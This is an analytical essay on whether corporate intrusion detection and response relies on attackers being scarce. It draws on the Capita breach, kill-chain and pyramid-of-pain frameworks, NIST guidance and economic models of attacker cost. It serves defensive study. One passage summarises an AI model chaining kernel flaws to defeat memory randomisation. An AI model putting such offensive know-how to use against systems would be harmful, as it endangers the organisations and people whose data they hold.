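# Whether Enterprise Detection and Response Assumes Attackers Are Scarce

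## How companies detect intrusions, and four ways attackers could be scarce

Enterprise detection and response is the branch of computer security that deals with attackers who have got into an organisation's network despite preventive measures such as passwords, firewalls and software updates. Software records activity on computers and servers, other software searches the records for signs of an intrusion, and a team of people investigates and tries to evict the intruder before any serious theft or sabotage. Large organisations do this themselves, hire a contractor, or combine the two.

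Enterprise detection and response developed when attacks took skilled people a good deal of time. That may be changing with AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task by using tools and acting on the results, without a person directing each step. Some in the industry now argue that established defences relied on attackers being scarce. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, told network teams in *Preparing Your Networks for the "AI Storm"* (2026) to stop expecting to have weeks to patch the edge of a network and years to refresh the equipment inside it. "Scarce" can mean several things, and nobody can test the claim without separating them. This section first looks at how a real intrusion unfolded and where each part of the defence came in.

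### One intrusion, step by step

At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, an employee of Capita, a British outsourcing company whose services include pension administration, unknowingly downloaded a malicious file. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, reconstructed the next nine days almost to the minute in its *Penalty Notice* (2025), which fined two Capita companies a combined £14 million.

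Prevention had already failed by the time the file ran. Eight minutes after the download, Capita's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software flagged the activity. EDR runs on individual computers and servers, records what happens on them, picks out suspicious behaviour and can cut a machine off from the network. The alert went to the company's security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from across the organisation and raises alerts from them. A task appeared for the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to intrusions. The alert had the second-highest of four priority levels and pointed to a "runbook", a written procedure for analysing and containing the threat.

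Capita's target was to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but its SOC took 58 hours to quarantine the machine. The SOC had one analyst per shift, and since November 2022 it had met the target for fewer than 30% of alerts at that priority. Capita said the SOC was dealing with far more alerts than normal. The ICO accepted that alerts had risen in March but gave the point little weight, because the SOC had done no better in quieter months. Capita also said that its EDR had stopped the suspect process at once. The ICO found the evidence for this contradictory, and noted that the process had run long enough to give the attacker a foothold.

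At 12:21 on the first day, the attacker logged on to another machine with an administrator account. Layered defence puts several controls in series, so that an attacker who passes one still meets the next. One such layer should have been the separation of administrator accounts into tiers, which limits what a single stolen account can open. Capita had no tiers, although the weakness had been raised at least three times, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). By the time of the quarantine, the attacker was established elsewhere. Staff took three more machines offline on 28 March and declared a major incident the next morning. That evening the attacker began stealing data, eventually taking nearly a terabyte, including records on 6.6 million people. Early on 31 March the attacker deployed ransomware, which locks an organisation out of its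 own systems so that the attacker can demand payment, and reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts.

Two other parts of a modern defence could have acted on this timeline. One is behavioural monitoring, which looks for unusual or harmful activity instead of known malicious files or addresses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a government guide, describes a SIEM that keeps a baseline of normal business activity and raises an alert when something departs from it. An administrator account used from an unfamiliar machine would depart from the baseline, and so would a terabyte leaving the network in two days, whatever tools the attacker used. But a SIEM that takes in too much data with loose rules raises many false alarms, and tired analysts then miss the real ones or respond to them late. The Directorate considers this problem more common than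 rules that are too insensitive.

The other is SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), software that runs prepared steps, called playbooks, when certain alerts arrive. A playbook can quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke a user's credentials without waiting for a person. Capita's SOC could not isolate a device automatically, so the quarantine had to wait for its one analyst. A playbook that quarantined the laptop at 08:00 would have acted more than four hours before the attacker used the administrator account. The ICO concluded that a quarantine within the hour, or at the very least within four, would probably have confined the attack to a single device. It reached that judgment after the event and on the balance of probabilities, though Capita admitted the findings as part of its settlement. A badly configured playbook will also cut off staff who are doing nothing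 wrong, so the Australian guide advises organisations without an experienced security team to get their SIEM working first. It treats SOAR as a help to human responders that will never replace them.

### Dwell time, breakout time and time to exploit

One standard measure security firms use to summarise timelines like Capita's is dwell time, the number of days between an attacker's first access and its detection. Capita's dwell time depends on what counts as detection, because the software raised an alert after eight minutes, an analyst acted on it after nearly two and a half days, and managers declared a major incident after a week. A short dwell time is therefore little guide to the harm done unless someone responded promptly to the detection.

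Breakout time is the time an attacker takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. At Capita it was at most four and a half hours. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that tracks the measure every year, put the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes. The ICO compared Capita's response target with those of 16 other SOC services, which on average promised to respond to similar alerts in a little over an hour. If both averages are representative, a typical SOC that meets its target will often respond after the attacker has reached a second machine.

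The third measure, time to exploit, starts before any particular company is involved. It runs from the patch or disclosure of a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use, to its first known use in an attack anywhere. An exploit is a working way of using the flaw to gain access or control. Capita's attacker appears to have come in through a deceptive download, so an American case is a better example. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reported that attackers entered a large federal agency on 11 July 2024 through a flaw in map-server software disclosed on 30 June, 11 days earlier. Other attackers may have used the flaw sooner, so its time to exploit was 11 days or less.

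The rest of that case went much as Capita's did. The agency's EDR flagged one of the attackers' tools on 15 July, and nobody noticed. On 24 July the attackers got into a second server through the same flaw. By then CISA had added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, which federal agencies must patch by set dates. The agency's deadline had not yet passed. On 31 July further alerts led the SOC to contain a database server. CISA says the intrusion went undetected for three weeks, so it counted up to when people recognised the intrusion and ignored the alert on the fourth day.

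Time to exploit is negative when attackers use a software flaw before the vendor issues a fix, which makes the flaw a zero-day. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimated that the mean for 2025 was minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026). This mean covers only exploited vulnerabilities, and most vulnerabilities are never exploited.

### What "scarce" could mean

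A claim that attackers are scarce could mean that there are few exploits, few people to carry out attacks, few intrusions or little variety in attackers' tools. These claims rest on different evidence and matter to different defences.

*Scarce exploits.* On this reading, finding a vulnerability and turning it into a working exploit is slow and expensive. If so, defenders usually have time to patch, and a deadline of two or three weeks is reasonable. Data on the time and money needed to produce a working exploit would test the claim, as would data on time to exploit. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), guidance from the developer of the Claude models, advises companies to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, on the ground that AI models are good at working back from a published patch to the flaw it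 fixes. Many intrusions would still happen even if companies patched every flaw in time. Exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and the Capita attacker seems not to have needed one.

*Scarce operators.* Once attackers are inside a network, someone has to find out what it contains, obtain better access and reach something worth taking, and few people can do this well. Both the number of intrusions one person can run and the skill each one requires can be measured. Attackers had found ways to rely less on skill before AI agents arrived. Bruce Schneier's *The NSA's New Risk Analysis*, drawing on Edward Snowden's disclosures, describes how the US National Security Agency gave its operators a detailed flowchart so that people of middling ability could carry out advanced operations by following procedures. Criminal groups get a similar result by dividing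 the work. One group gains access and passes it to another, which steals data or demands a ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time for this handover has fallen from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds.

*Scarce intrusions.* An organisation may receive thousands of alerts and still face few serious intrusions at once. Staffing tends to reflect this, because a SOC that could handle several emergencies together would be mostly idle in an ordinary week. Anthropic makes the assumption explicit when it observes that the standard rehearsal involves one critical vulnerability with a working exploit, and suggests rehearsing five incidents in the same week. Capita is weak evidence on this point, because its SOC failed with a single intrusion under way and no higher-priority alert open. The case shows how little slack a company may have, but not how a well-staffed team would cope with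 several intrusions at once.

*Scarce variety.* Attackers reuse tools, servers and methods. When one victim finds a malicious file, others can block it, and security companies sell that service on a large scale. CISA published the addresses and file fingerprints from its federal case, where the attackers had relied on publicly available tools. Such lists are useful only while attackers reuse what is on them. Reuse also makes detection a deterrent, because an attacker who has spent heavily on a tool does not want to expose it. The NSA operators in Schneier's account had orders to stop if they found a security product on the target machine. Cheap, disposable tools would weaken both blocking and deterrence. Behavioural monitoring depends less on repetition because it looks for abnormal actions rather than familiar files. Kutscher recommends it over fixed lists for this reason.

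Any of these claims could be false while the others hold. If exploits became easy to get but skilled operators stayed rare, attackers would have more ways in, but a given company might see about as many intrusions as before. If agents could run whole intrusions but found exploits no faster than people do, more attacks would start from stolen passwords and deceptive downloads, and faster patching would do little to stop them. A defence can also depend on one kind of scarcity and not on the others. For example, a three-week patching deadline relies on exploits being slow to appear, while a SOC with one analyst per shift relies on intrusions being few.

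Anthropic draws a related distinction between friction and hard barriers. Friction, such as a limit on how fast someone can try passwords, makes an attack slower or more expensive. A hard barrier, such as the absence of a network path, makes a step impossible no matter how many times the attacker tries. Friction works by using up an attacker's time and patience, so it is less useful if agents supply both at low cost.

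### Why the premise may be wrong

A serious objection to this is that people in the field designed detection and response expecting some attacker to get in, and a defence built on that expectation need not depend on exploits being rare. This approach is called "assume breach", and Microsoft dates its own strategy of that name to 2009. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who led the NSA's work on protecting national security information, told a conference that the agency had to build its systems assuming adversaries would get in, according to Fox News' *NSA speaks out on WikiLeaks cybersecurity*. Microsoft (2016) invited customers to consider what they might gain by shifting resources from preventing attacks to detecting and responding to breaches of their most valuable assets.

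The Capita timeline showed the practical consequences. Microsoft's *CDOC best practices* (2019), from the company's Cyber Defense Operations Center, prioritises detecting an intruder quickly and evicting them, with other controls to compensate if one area fails. Microsoft's *Using Zero Trust principles to protect against sophisticated attacks like Solorigate* (2021) adds redundant security mechanisms, the search for anomalies and, where possible, automated response. It was written after a campaign in which attackers reached many organisations through a trusted supplier's software updates. For a company that works this way, a cheaper exploit means that an intrusion it had already planned for happens sooner.

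Splunk's *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics* disputes that this is enough, though Splunk sells SIEM software and so has an interest in the answer. The essay starts from the usual case for assuming breach, in which an intruder has to explore, settle in and move around without setting off a single alert, while the defender needs only one successful intervention. Every minute inside uses up some of the intruder's resources, and exposure ruins the infrastructure and methods behind the attack. But the essay argues that this reasoning assumes an intruder who works at human speed. An agent that completes the whole sequence in minutes gives the defender far less time to intervene.

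The two positions are less opposed than they look. Assuming breach addresses the worry about exploits, because it presumes the attacker can get in. But that assumption alone does not establish how many intruders a SOC can handle in the same week, how quickly they move once inside, or whether the next one will resemble the last.

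## What the founding documents of detection and response assume

The early texts of modern detection mostly assume that attackers will get in, sometimes with exploits nobody has seen before. They rely on the next intruder resembling the last, because they assume that attackers have limited time and money and will therefore reuse their tools and habits.

### Attackers who repeat themselves

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) described how the defence contractor Lockheed Martin dealt with well-funded groups that came back for years in search of military and commercial secrets. Hutchins and his colleagues argued that, against such groups, conventional incident response was wrong to start only after a compromise and to treat every compromise as the result of a fixable flaw. These groups often had zero-days, which patches and antivirus software could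 not stop.

The paper's alternative was the intrusion kill chain, a name adapted from American military targeting doctrine. The chain has seven stages. An attacker studies the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, and exploits a flaw or a person to make it run. The file then installs a backdoor, which gives the attacker lasting access, and opens a channel for controlling the machine. Only then can the attacker pursue the final goal, usually data theft. The attacker needs every stage to succeed, so a defender who breaks any one of them stops the attempt. For each stage, the paper lists tools that could detect the attacker's action, deny it, or otherwise interfere with it. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software on the machine may detect the attempt, and a patch denies it.

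Stopping one attempt does not achieve much against a group that will try again next week. The more original part of the method is that analysts then reconstruct the whole chain, including the stages that a blocked attack never reached, and add every identifying detail to their defences. An attacker who later changes only one part of the operation runs into defences built against the rest. This works because, as the paper states, "adversaries must re-use tools and infrastructure" for an intrusion to be economical.

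In their case study, Lockheed Martin's team caught an email sent to five employees on 3 March 2009. Its malicious attachment exploited a flaw in PDF software that Adobe had acknowledged but not yet patched. A similar email came the next day. A third arrived on 23 March with a different subject and file type, and an exploit for a PowerPoint flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about. Microsoft issued a patch 50 days later. The team still stopped the third email because the attackers had reused their installer, their backdoor and an internet address from the earlier attempts.

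The kill chain therefore depends on variety in attacks being scarce, not exploits, and on the same attackers returning often enough for defenders to learn from them. The case study is fairly thin support for this, since it covers one campaign that the defenders chose as an illustration. They linked its three emails by their common features, so an attempt that shared nothing with earlier ones would not have shown up as part of the campaign. Hutchins and colleagues attributed repetition to convenience, personal preference or ignorance, and left it to later research to model what attackers gain and spend.

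The authors also wrote that antivirus software had significantly reduced the risk from self-spreading viruses and worms, and that the new danger came from intrusions people operated manually, with "hands on the keyboard". An AI agent can run without a person at the keyboard, like a worm, and adjust to what it finds, like an operator. The method would still work against an agent that reused its tools. But the authors inferred reuse from the cost of building new tools, and an agent may be able to build them cheaply.

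Two years later, in February 2013, the security firm Mandiant published a large report on a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese military. Defenders rushed to block the web domains it listed, but the security analyst David Bianco saw little discussion of an appendix on the behaviour of more than 40 of the group's tools. Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks the details that defenders collect by how much trouble attackers have when defenders block them.

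The lowest levels are file fingerprints, each of which matches one exact file, and internet addresses, which a competent attacker replaces almost without noticing. Domain names are slightly more trouble because someone has to register them and wait up to a day or two for them to work everywhere. The next level is the distinctive traces that tools leave on machines and networks. Blocking these forces the attacker to rework the tool. If defenders get good enough at recognising the tool itself, the attacker has to find or build another and learn to use it. The top level is the attacker's tactics and procedures, meaning how the attacker works whatever the tool. An attacker who can no longer use them has to "learn new behaviors", which Bianco thought was the most time-consuming demand a defender could make. An attacker who lost a wide range of tactics and procedures would have to give up or start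 from scratch, and Bianco thought that giving up would probably look attractive.

Nearly all the burdens the pyramid describes are demands on a skilled person's time, so it depends on operators being scarce as well as variety. Bianco never claimed that the bottom levels take attackers much effort, and cheap AI labour would change little there. It would matter more at the middle levels, where attackers have to do research, develop software and train.

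The top level is harder to judge because behavioural monitoring could work for two reasons. Bianco's is that new habits take a long time to learn. The other is that an intruder may have few alternatives, since anyone who wants to steal a company's data has to read it and move it somewhere else, however fast they learn. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) gave only the first kind of reason in *Summiting the Pyramid*, which presents a detection method from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the American non-profit MITRE. They wrote that the higher up the pyramid a defender detects, the greater the cost to the adversary. If that were the only reason, behavioural monitoring would weaken as learning became easier. If a lack of alternatives is the main reason, it could hold up well.

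### Incidents that come one at a time

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency whose security guidance many organisations follow, made a different assumption in its 2012 guide to incident response. The guide presented the work as a cycle in which a team prepared, handled an incident, held a formal review and used the lessons to prepare for the next one. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced that guide, explains why the cycle once made sense. Incidents in 2012 were "relatively rare", most were narrow in scope, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. A separate group could do the job intermittently.

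The same document says those conditions no longer hold. Incidents now "occur frequently" and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months. The document therefore treats response as part of how the whole organisation manages risk, and recommends that teams share lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for recovery to end.

No other official text states so plainly that a standard model of response needed intrusions to be scarce. However, this one describes 2012 in hindsight, from 2025, and gives no incident counts for either year. It attributes the long recoveries to the breadth, complexity and changeable nature of modern incidents, so the premise of scarcity was already weakening before AI agents became a common worry. Incidents that come often and last for weeks will also overlap, so team size has to depend on how many are open at once.

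### Making an intruder's work expensive

NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), a guide to designing systems that keep working during an attack, assumes that "the adversary will breach defenses" and stay for a long time. It adds that the intruder may never be detected, so many of its techniques do not rely on detection. These include dividing the network into segments in advance, keeping redundant copies, planting decoys and limiting what each account may do. A segment boundary that lets nothing through works as well against a hundred intruders as against one, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

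Other techniques in the guidance, such as isolating part of a running network, begin only when someone or something suspects an attack, so they share any weaknesses in the detection. When NIST announced the guidance, it also described a broader aim of limiting damage by obstructing intruders' movement and "increasing their work factor", meaning the effort needed to get past a protection. This assumes that effort is scarce even for the expert and well-resourced attackers NIST had in mind. The assumption is reasonable for a group with a few dozen specialists but weaker for one that can run many agents in parallel for little money.

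Zero trust, on which NIST published separate guidance in 2020, removes the advantage of already being inside the network. It checks each request for access instead of trusting a machine because of its location. As long as the checks are sound, the approach does not need exploits or intrusions to be rare. However, it is vulnerable to requests from stolen but valid accounts, so it does need attackers to have trouble getting accounts.

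### The dispute over friction

In April 2026, people began to argue openly about how much protection comes from the effort an attack requires. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported on an Anthropic model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities with little or no human help. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix their software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues also warned about protections that make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible". A model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly, so protections that work mainly by slowing attackers down may become considerably weaker, while hard barriers remain important.

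That passage is about protections built into software such as operating systems, which make flaws hard to exploit. It is not about company networks, although Anthropic's guidance for companies applies the same distinction to them. In the tests behind the passage, the model scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but the kernel's layered protections kept it from exploiting any of them. When it started from an ordinary user account on the machine itself, it gained full control by combining several flaws.

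One of the protections it got past was the random placement of the system's code in memory, which Carlini and colleagues list as a hard barrier. The model used a second flaw that revealed the placement. Random placement makes guessing hard, but it can fail when an attacker has a second vulnerability. A hard barrier made of software therefore still depends on flaws in or around it being scarce, and the distinction between friction and barriers does not solve the problem of cheap exploits.

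Two days later SpecterOps, which sells software for mapping how intruders could move through an organisation, applied the argument to security teams. *Mythos, Machine-Speed Exploitation, and the Growing Importance of Identity Attack Paths* (2026) claims that these teams had long worked with "a certain amount of offensive friction in mind". Detection, patching and containment all had to fit within the delay this friction created.

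SpecterOps argues that if that interval shrinks, what an intruder can reach from the first machine matters more. A flaw in a popular product is the same everywhere, but the route from one laptop to the customer database depends on how a particular company has set up its accounts and permissions. AI makes this worse even if it discovers no new routes, because it gives attackers more starting points and shortens the time between the start and the goal. SpecterOps therefore advises removing routes, which would count as a hard barrier. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion and offers no measurements, but the reasoning applies equally to a company that maps its routes by hand.

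The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a briefing for heads of security, lists "exploit scarcity" among the assumptions that may no longer hold, along with assumptions about patching windows and the frequency of incidents. It still advises companies to put more effort into segmentation, egress filtering (which restricts the connections that can leave a network), and multifactor authentication (which asks for more than a password at login). It argues that these familiar controls all continue to make things harder for attackers.

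That only half answers the warning about friction, since making things harder is what friction does. The briefing's best example works differently. It credits egress filtering with blocking every public exploit for Log4j, a logging component found in 2021 to have a severe flaw. The filter removed a connection those exploits needed rather than making them slower or more expensive, so a thousand attempts with them would have fared no better than one.

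The same control can be a barrier in one company and friction in another. A boundary between two parts of a network is a barrier if no account can cross it, but little more than a delay if one administrator's password opens both sides, as was effectively the case at Capita. To find out what it depends on, a company therefore has to know how it has configured its controls, not just how many it has.

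A third view is that this is the wrong argument. *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, an article from the security consultancy TrustedSec, argues that the bigger problem for most organisations is still stolen credentials, phishing, known vulnerabilities and networks in which an intruder can move around too easily. It also describes a time when Metasploit, a publicly available testing toolkit, came with working browser exploits. Attackers abused Java applets, small programs that ran inside web pages, until the default settings had to change. On this account, some kinds of exploits were plentiful years ago, and the lasting remedy was again a barrier, in this case switching off the feature.

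Metasploit is an imperfect precedent because its exploits were mostly for flaws that defenders already knew about. But the Cloud Security Alliance, on the other side of the debate, lends some support to TrustedSec's point about how intrusions begin. It concedes that the shorter time to exploit has not yet caused a proportional rise in damage, and that many of the worst recent incidents started with stolen credentials, deception or a compromised supplier. If most intrusions never depended on a new exploit, making exploits easier to produce would by itself change less than the April announcement suggested.

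### What six defences presuppose

The assumptions behind some defences are easier to see in complaints from 2026 than in any founding text. Patching deadlines, for example, assume that attackers need time to turn a published fix into a working exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, this used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks for each flaw. Software makers relied on the same delay when they reserved emergency releases for flaws already under attack and held other fixes for the next scheduled update. Deadlines also assume a manageable number of urgent patches. The Cloud Security Alliance says that companies designed their prioritisation methods for dozens of critical vulnerabilities a month, and it now expects hundreds.

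Shared threat indicators have a related problem, because somebody has to be attacked before there is anything to share. The same briefing points out that a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities cannot include a new one.

SOAR playbooks run quickly once they start, but they may have to wait for a person to authorise them. The briefing counts authorisation delays among the parts of detection and response "designed for human-paced threats", and recommends approving containment steps in advance. Advance approval reduces the delay, but it does not help with an intrusion that no one foresaw when writing the playbook.

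The assumption about human responders is mostly that there are enough of them. Carlini and colleagues expect incidents to rise as more vulnerabilities are discovered, and think most response teams will not be able to hire enough people to keep up. They would have models sort the alerts and do much of the technical work of an investigation, while people decide what matters. This could ease the shortage of analysts, but whether it is enough depends on how many intrusions happen at once and how many decisions still need a person.

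Each of these assumptions can be wrong, and for each there is a finding that would count against it.

| Defence | What it presupposes | What would show this to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Patching deadlines | Exploits take longer to appear than companies take to patch, and urgent patches are few enough to handle. | Attackers regularly use flaws before the deadline passes, or before a patch exists, and do so against ordinary companies. |
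| Preventive layers | Friction costs attackers more than they are willing to spend, or at least one layer is a hard barrier with no usable flaw. | Agents cheaply and repeatedly get through well-configured networks, including the layers that defenders regarded as barriers. |
| Shared threat indicators | Attackers reuse files, addresses and tools for long enough that one victim's experience helps the next. | Most malicious files and addresses appear at only one victim, or go out of use before others receive the list. |
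| Behavioural monitoring | Intruders have to do things that staff rarely do, because other ways of working are slow to learn or do not exist. | Intruders often reach their goal without raising an alert, at a sensitivity that analysts can live with. |
| SOAR playbooks | Someone can foresee the type of intrusion, and the steps finish before serious harm is done. | Intruders reach their goal before a pre-approved playbook finishes, or most serious intrusions match no playbook. |
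| Human responders | Serious intrusions seldom overlap, and there is time to investigate between the alert and the harm. | Well-staffed teams that meet their response targets still act too late, or several serious intrusions at once become normal. |

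## What simple models predict when attacks become cheap

Many organisations with poor security escape serious harm for years, and the usual explanation is that attacking them has not been worth the trouble. Security economists have modelled this explanation, and simple arithmetic does something similar for detection and response. These models can show which defences would fail if attacks kept getting cheaper, and how suddenly, but not how cheap attacks have already become.

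### Why attackers left most weak targets alone

Florêncio and Herley (2011) noted in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that most ordinary internet users chose weak passwords, reused them and put off updates, yet by the estimates they cited, fewer than one in twenty had an account hijacked in a year. If security is only as strong as its weakest link, nearly all of these users should have come to harm. They argued that the weakest-link rule describes one determined attacker facing one victim. There were about two billion users and far fewer attackers, so most users could not have had an attacker of their own.

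Someone who attacks a crowd has to live off the average result. In their model, the expected profit of a campaign is:

(chance that no bank or other provider stops the fraud) × (sum over all users of the chance of success × the gain) − cost of the campaign

Suppose a few people use their dog's name as a password. An attacker could get into those accounts but does not know whose they are, and finding out the name of everybody's dog would cost far more than the accounts are worth. A bad security habit can therefore go unexploited as long as few people share it. Florêncio and Herley's model covers consumers and attackers who want money. It leaves out attackers who single out one victim, so it applies only loosely to large companies.

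*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) examines attackers who choose their victims. Some attacks, such as spam, cost little more for a million people than for a thousand, while others take work on each victim. In one documented campaign, 350 million spam emails brought in $2,800. At the American minimum wage, that sum pays for 386 hours of work, so an attacker who spent an hour on each victim would reach 386 people and would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per person to match the campaign. Tailoring the message makes up for very little of that difference. In a study that Herley cited, personalised phishing emails worked 72% of the time, against 16% for generic ones. Targeted attackers therefore need victims who are worth far more than average and whose value is visible.

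In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley gave a statistical reason why such victims are hard to find. Suppose one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker must succeed in one attack in 20 to cover costs. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Few signs are that informative. By the figures Herley used, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among those who do not. Without a very good sign, most of the vulnerable targets escape attack. Herley concluded that cost was "the principal brake on attacker effort", and that if attacks ever cost nothing, defenders would again face the worst case, in which every weakness matters.

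*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) examines when attackers bother to build a new exploit. In the model, an exploit is expensive to build and costs almost nothing to keep using, but it works on fewer machines as owners patch them. The attacker keeps using the old exploit until its declining returns make a new one worth the initial expense. The wait is longer if new exploits cost more to build, and shorter if they work on many machines that the old one could not reach. Exploiting a second flaw in the same version of the same program gains the attacker almost nothing, because the old exploit already works on those machines.

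They tested this on attack records that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million computers over up to three years. When two attacks on similar machines came 1,000 days apart, they still used the same exploit in about a fifth of cases. Attackers generally made heavy use of only one exploit per software version. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The published exploit code for one was a light reworking of the code for the other, so a second exploit took very little extra work, and attackers used both. This is only one case, but it is the closest the data come to testing what happens when exploits take little work to produce.

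The evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. The equation explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines attackers hit, and Allodi and colleagues acknowledged that a shortage of skilled exploit writers might produce the same pattern. Which explanation is right hardly matters for the question of AI agents, because agents that build exploits would ease a shortage of skill as well as a reluctance to spend.

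The three researchers conclude that if attackers use one exploit per software version, a company can often filter out that exploit and skip a patch that might break something. This is good advice only while a second exploit is expensive. In their model, the "all-powerful" attacker, who uses any flaw at any time, reappears as the cost of building exploits approaches zero.

### What falling costs change

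Lower costs quickly make more victims worth attacking. Suppose one attempt in 20 succeeds. If each attempt takes an hour of work at the minimum wage of $7.25, each success has to bring in $145 to break even. If an agent does the same work for ten cents, each success has to bring in only $2. Lower costs also ease the difficulty of finding profitable victims that Herley describes. If attempts became 100 times cheaper, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000, and a useful sign would have to be only five times as common among profitable targets as among unprofitable ones. A company's size or industry could plausibly be that informative.

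Tailored attacks by agents still differ from spam, however, because each additional victim uses some computing time. With spam, rewards grow faster than costs, so "you attack everyone as often as possible", Herley told a conference, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. An agent that cost ten cents per victim would reach 28,000 people for $2,800, the amount that paid for 350 million emails. Its operator would still have to choose victims, but could make money from much smaller ones.

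Cheaper exploits would have a similar effect on software. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers will be able to afford to target the "long tail", the many programs with few users each, which they used to ignore. Building an exploit costs about the same however many people use the program, so attackers have concentrated on popular ones. For example, a hypothetical $50,000 exploit costs five cents per machine if a million machines run the program and $100 per machine if 500 do. If agents cut the price to $500, the cost for the smaller program would fall to $1 per machine. The work is a position paper, and its conclusion depends on how far the price falls.

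One reason to worry less, given in *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), is that a flaw in a program with 0.1% of the market exposes very few machines. But 500 such programs with no users in common would together cover half the market. Attackers would need 500 exploits to reach that half, which is impractical if each takes weeks of skilled work but may be practical if agents work on all of them at once. Shared threat indicators would also help less, because few other companies would run the same program as a victim.

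Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply the economic argument to what they call trailing-edge organisations, which use old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that this neglect was fairly rational because people had to carry out most steps of an attack, few people had the training, and some of those who did feared arrest. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken all three restraints, because agents can do the work, coach unskilled attackers and leave fewer traces of personal habits for investigators to recognise.

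They also consider another explanation for the calm, that attackers hold back to avoid provoking governments. They answer that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as attackers multiply, and that attackers misjudge the damage anyway. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

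Some limits on attackers would remain even if attacks became cheap. Herley stressed that turning access into money is harder than getting access. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so password thieves needed accomplices, known as money mules, to move the money on before the banks noticed. The number of mules limited how much thieves could steal, however many passwords they had. This limit is probably weaker when the victim is a company, since ransomware lets an attacker demand payment from the victim directly.

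Competition also limits attackers' profits. *Small World*, an analysis of attackers who pursue the same victims, shows that several attackers always extract less in total than one would alone, and that this loss grows as good victims become rarer. Competition reduces criminals' profits more than it helps their victims, because a company with three intruders has more work to do than a company with one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that even if finding bugs becomes cheap, the price of a complete, dependable exploit will not necessarily fall to the cost of running a model.

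These limits apply to crime for profit. Attackers with other motives can do great harm for little return. Murphy and Stone note that the 2017 WannaCry attack, which the United States attributed to North Korea, caused more than $4 billion in losses and brought in about $250,000 in ransom.

Defenders can also use cheap labour to find flaws, which may matter more in the long run. Murphy and Stone summarise a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when both invest little and helps defenders when both invest a lot. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. If each side finds ten at random, the defender will probably have missed nine of the attacker's ten. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25 that the defender missed. At 90 each, the number falls back to about nine, and at 100 it is zero. The danger is greatest when each side finds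 half the flaws. The decline after that assumes that the maker fixes every flaw it finds and that companies install the fixes, but Murphy and Stone object that trailing-edge organisations do not install them.

### Paying to find flaws, or to respond faster

Cheaper attacks may also change how a defender should spend a limited budget. Economists often study such choices with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who invests in advance both in finding and fixing flaws before anyone uses them and in repairing the system sooner after an attacker gets in. The attacker sees these investments and decides how much effort to put into finding a flaw first.

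The attacker and defender then race to find flaws. If the attacker finds usable flaws at rate *a* and the defender finds and fixes them at rate *m*, the attacker wins with probability *a* / (*a* + *m*). After winning, the attacker keeps access until the defender repairs the system, which happens at rate *μ*, so the average stay is 1/*μ*. The attacker pays for search effort up front and earns a fixed amount per unit of time inside. Faster repair makes winning less valuable, so less search effort is worthwhile.

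Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attacker gives up entirely when

*m* × *μ* ≥ (value of access per unit of time × flaws found per unit of effort) / cost of a unit of effort.

The right-hand side is inversely proportional to the cost of effort, so if search costs an eighth as much, the product of the defender's two rates must be eight times as large. As the cost approaches zero, no finite defence deters anyone, which matches what Herley and Allodi et al. found by other methods.

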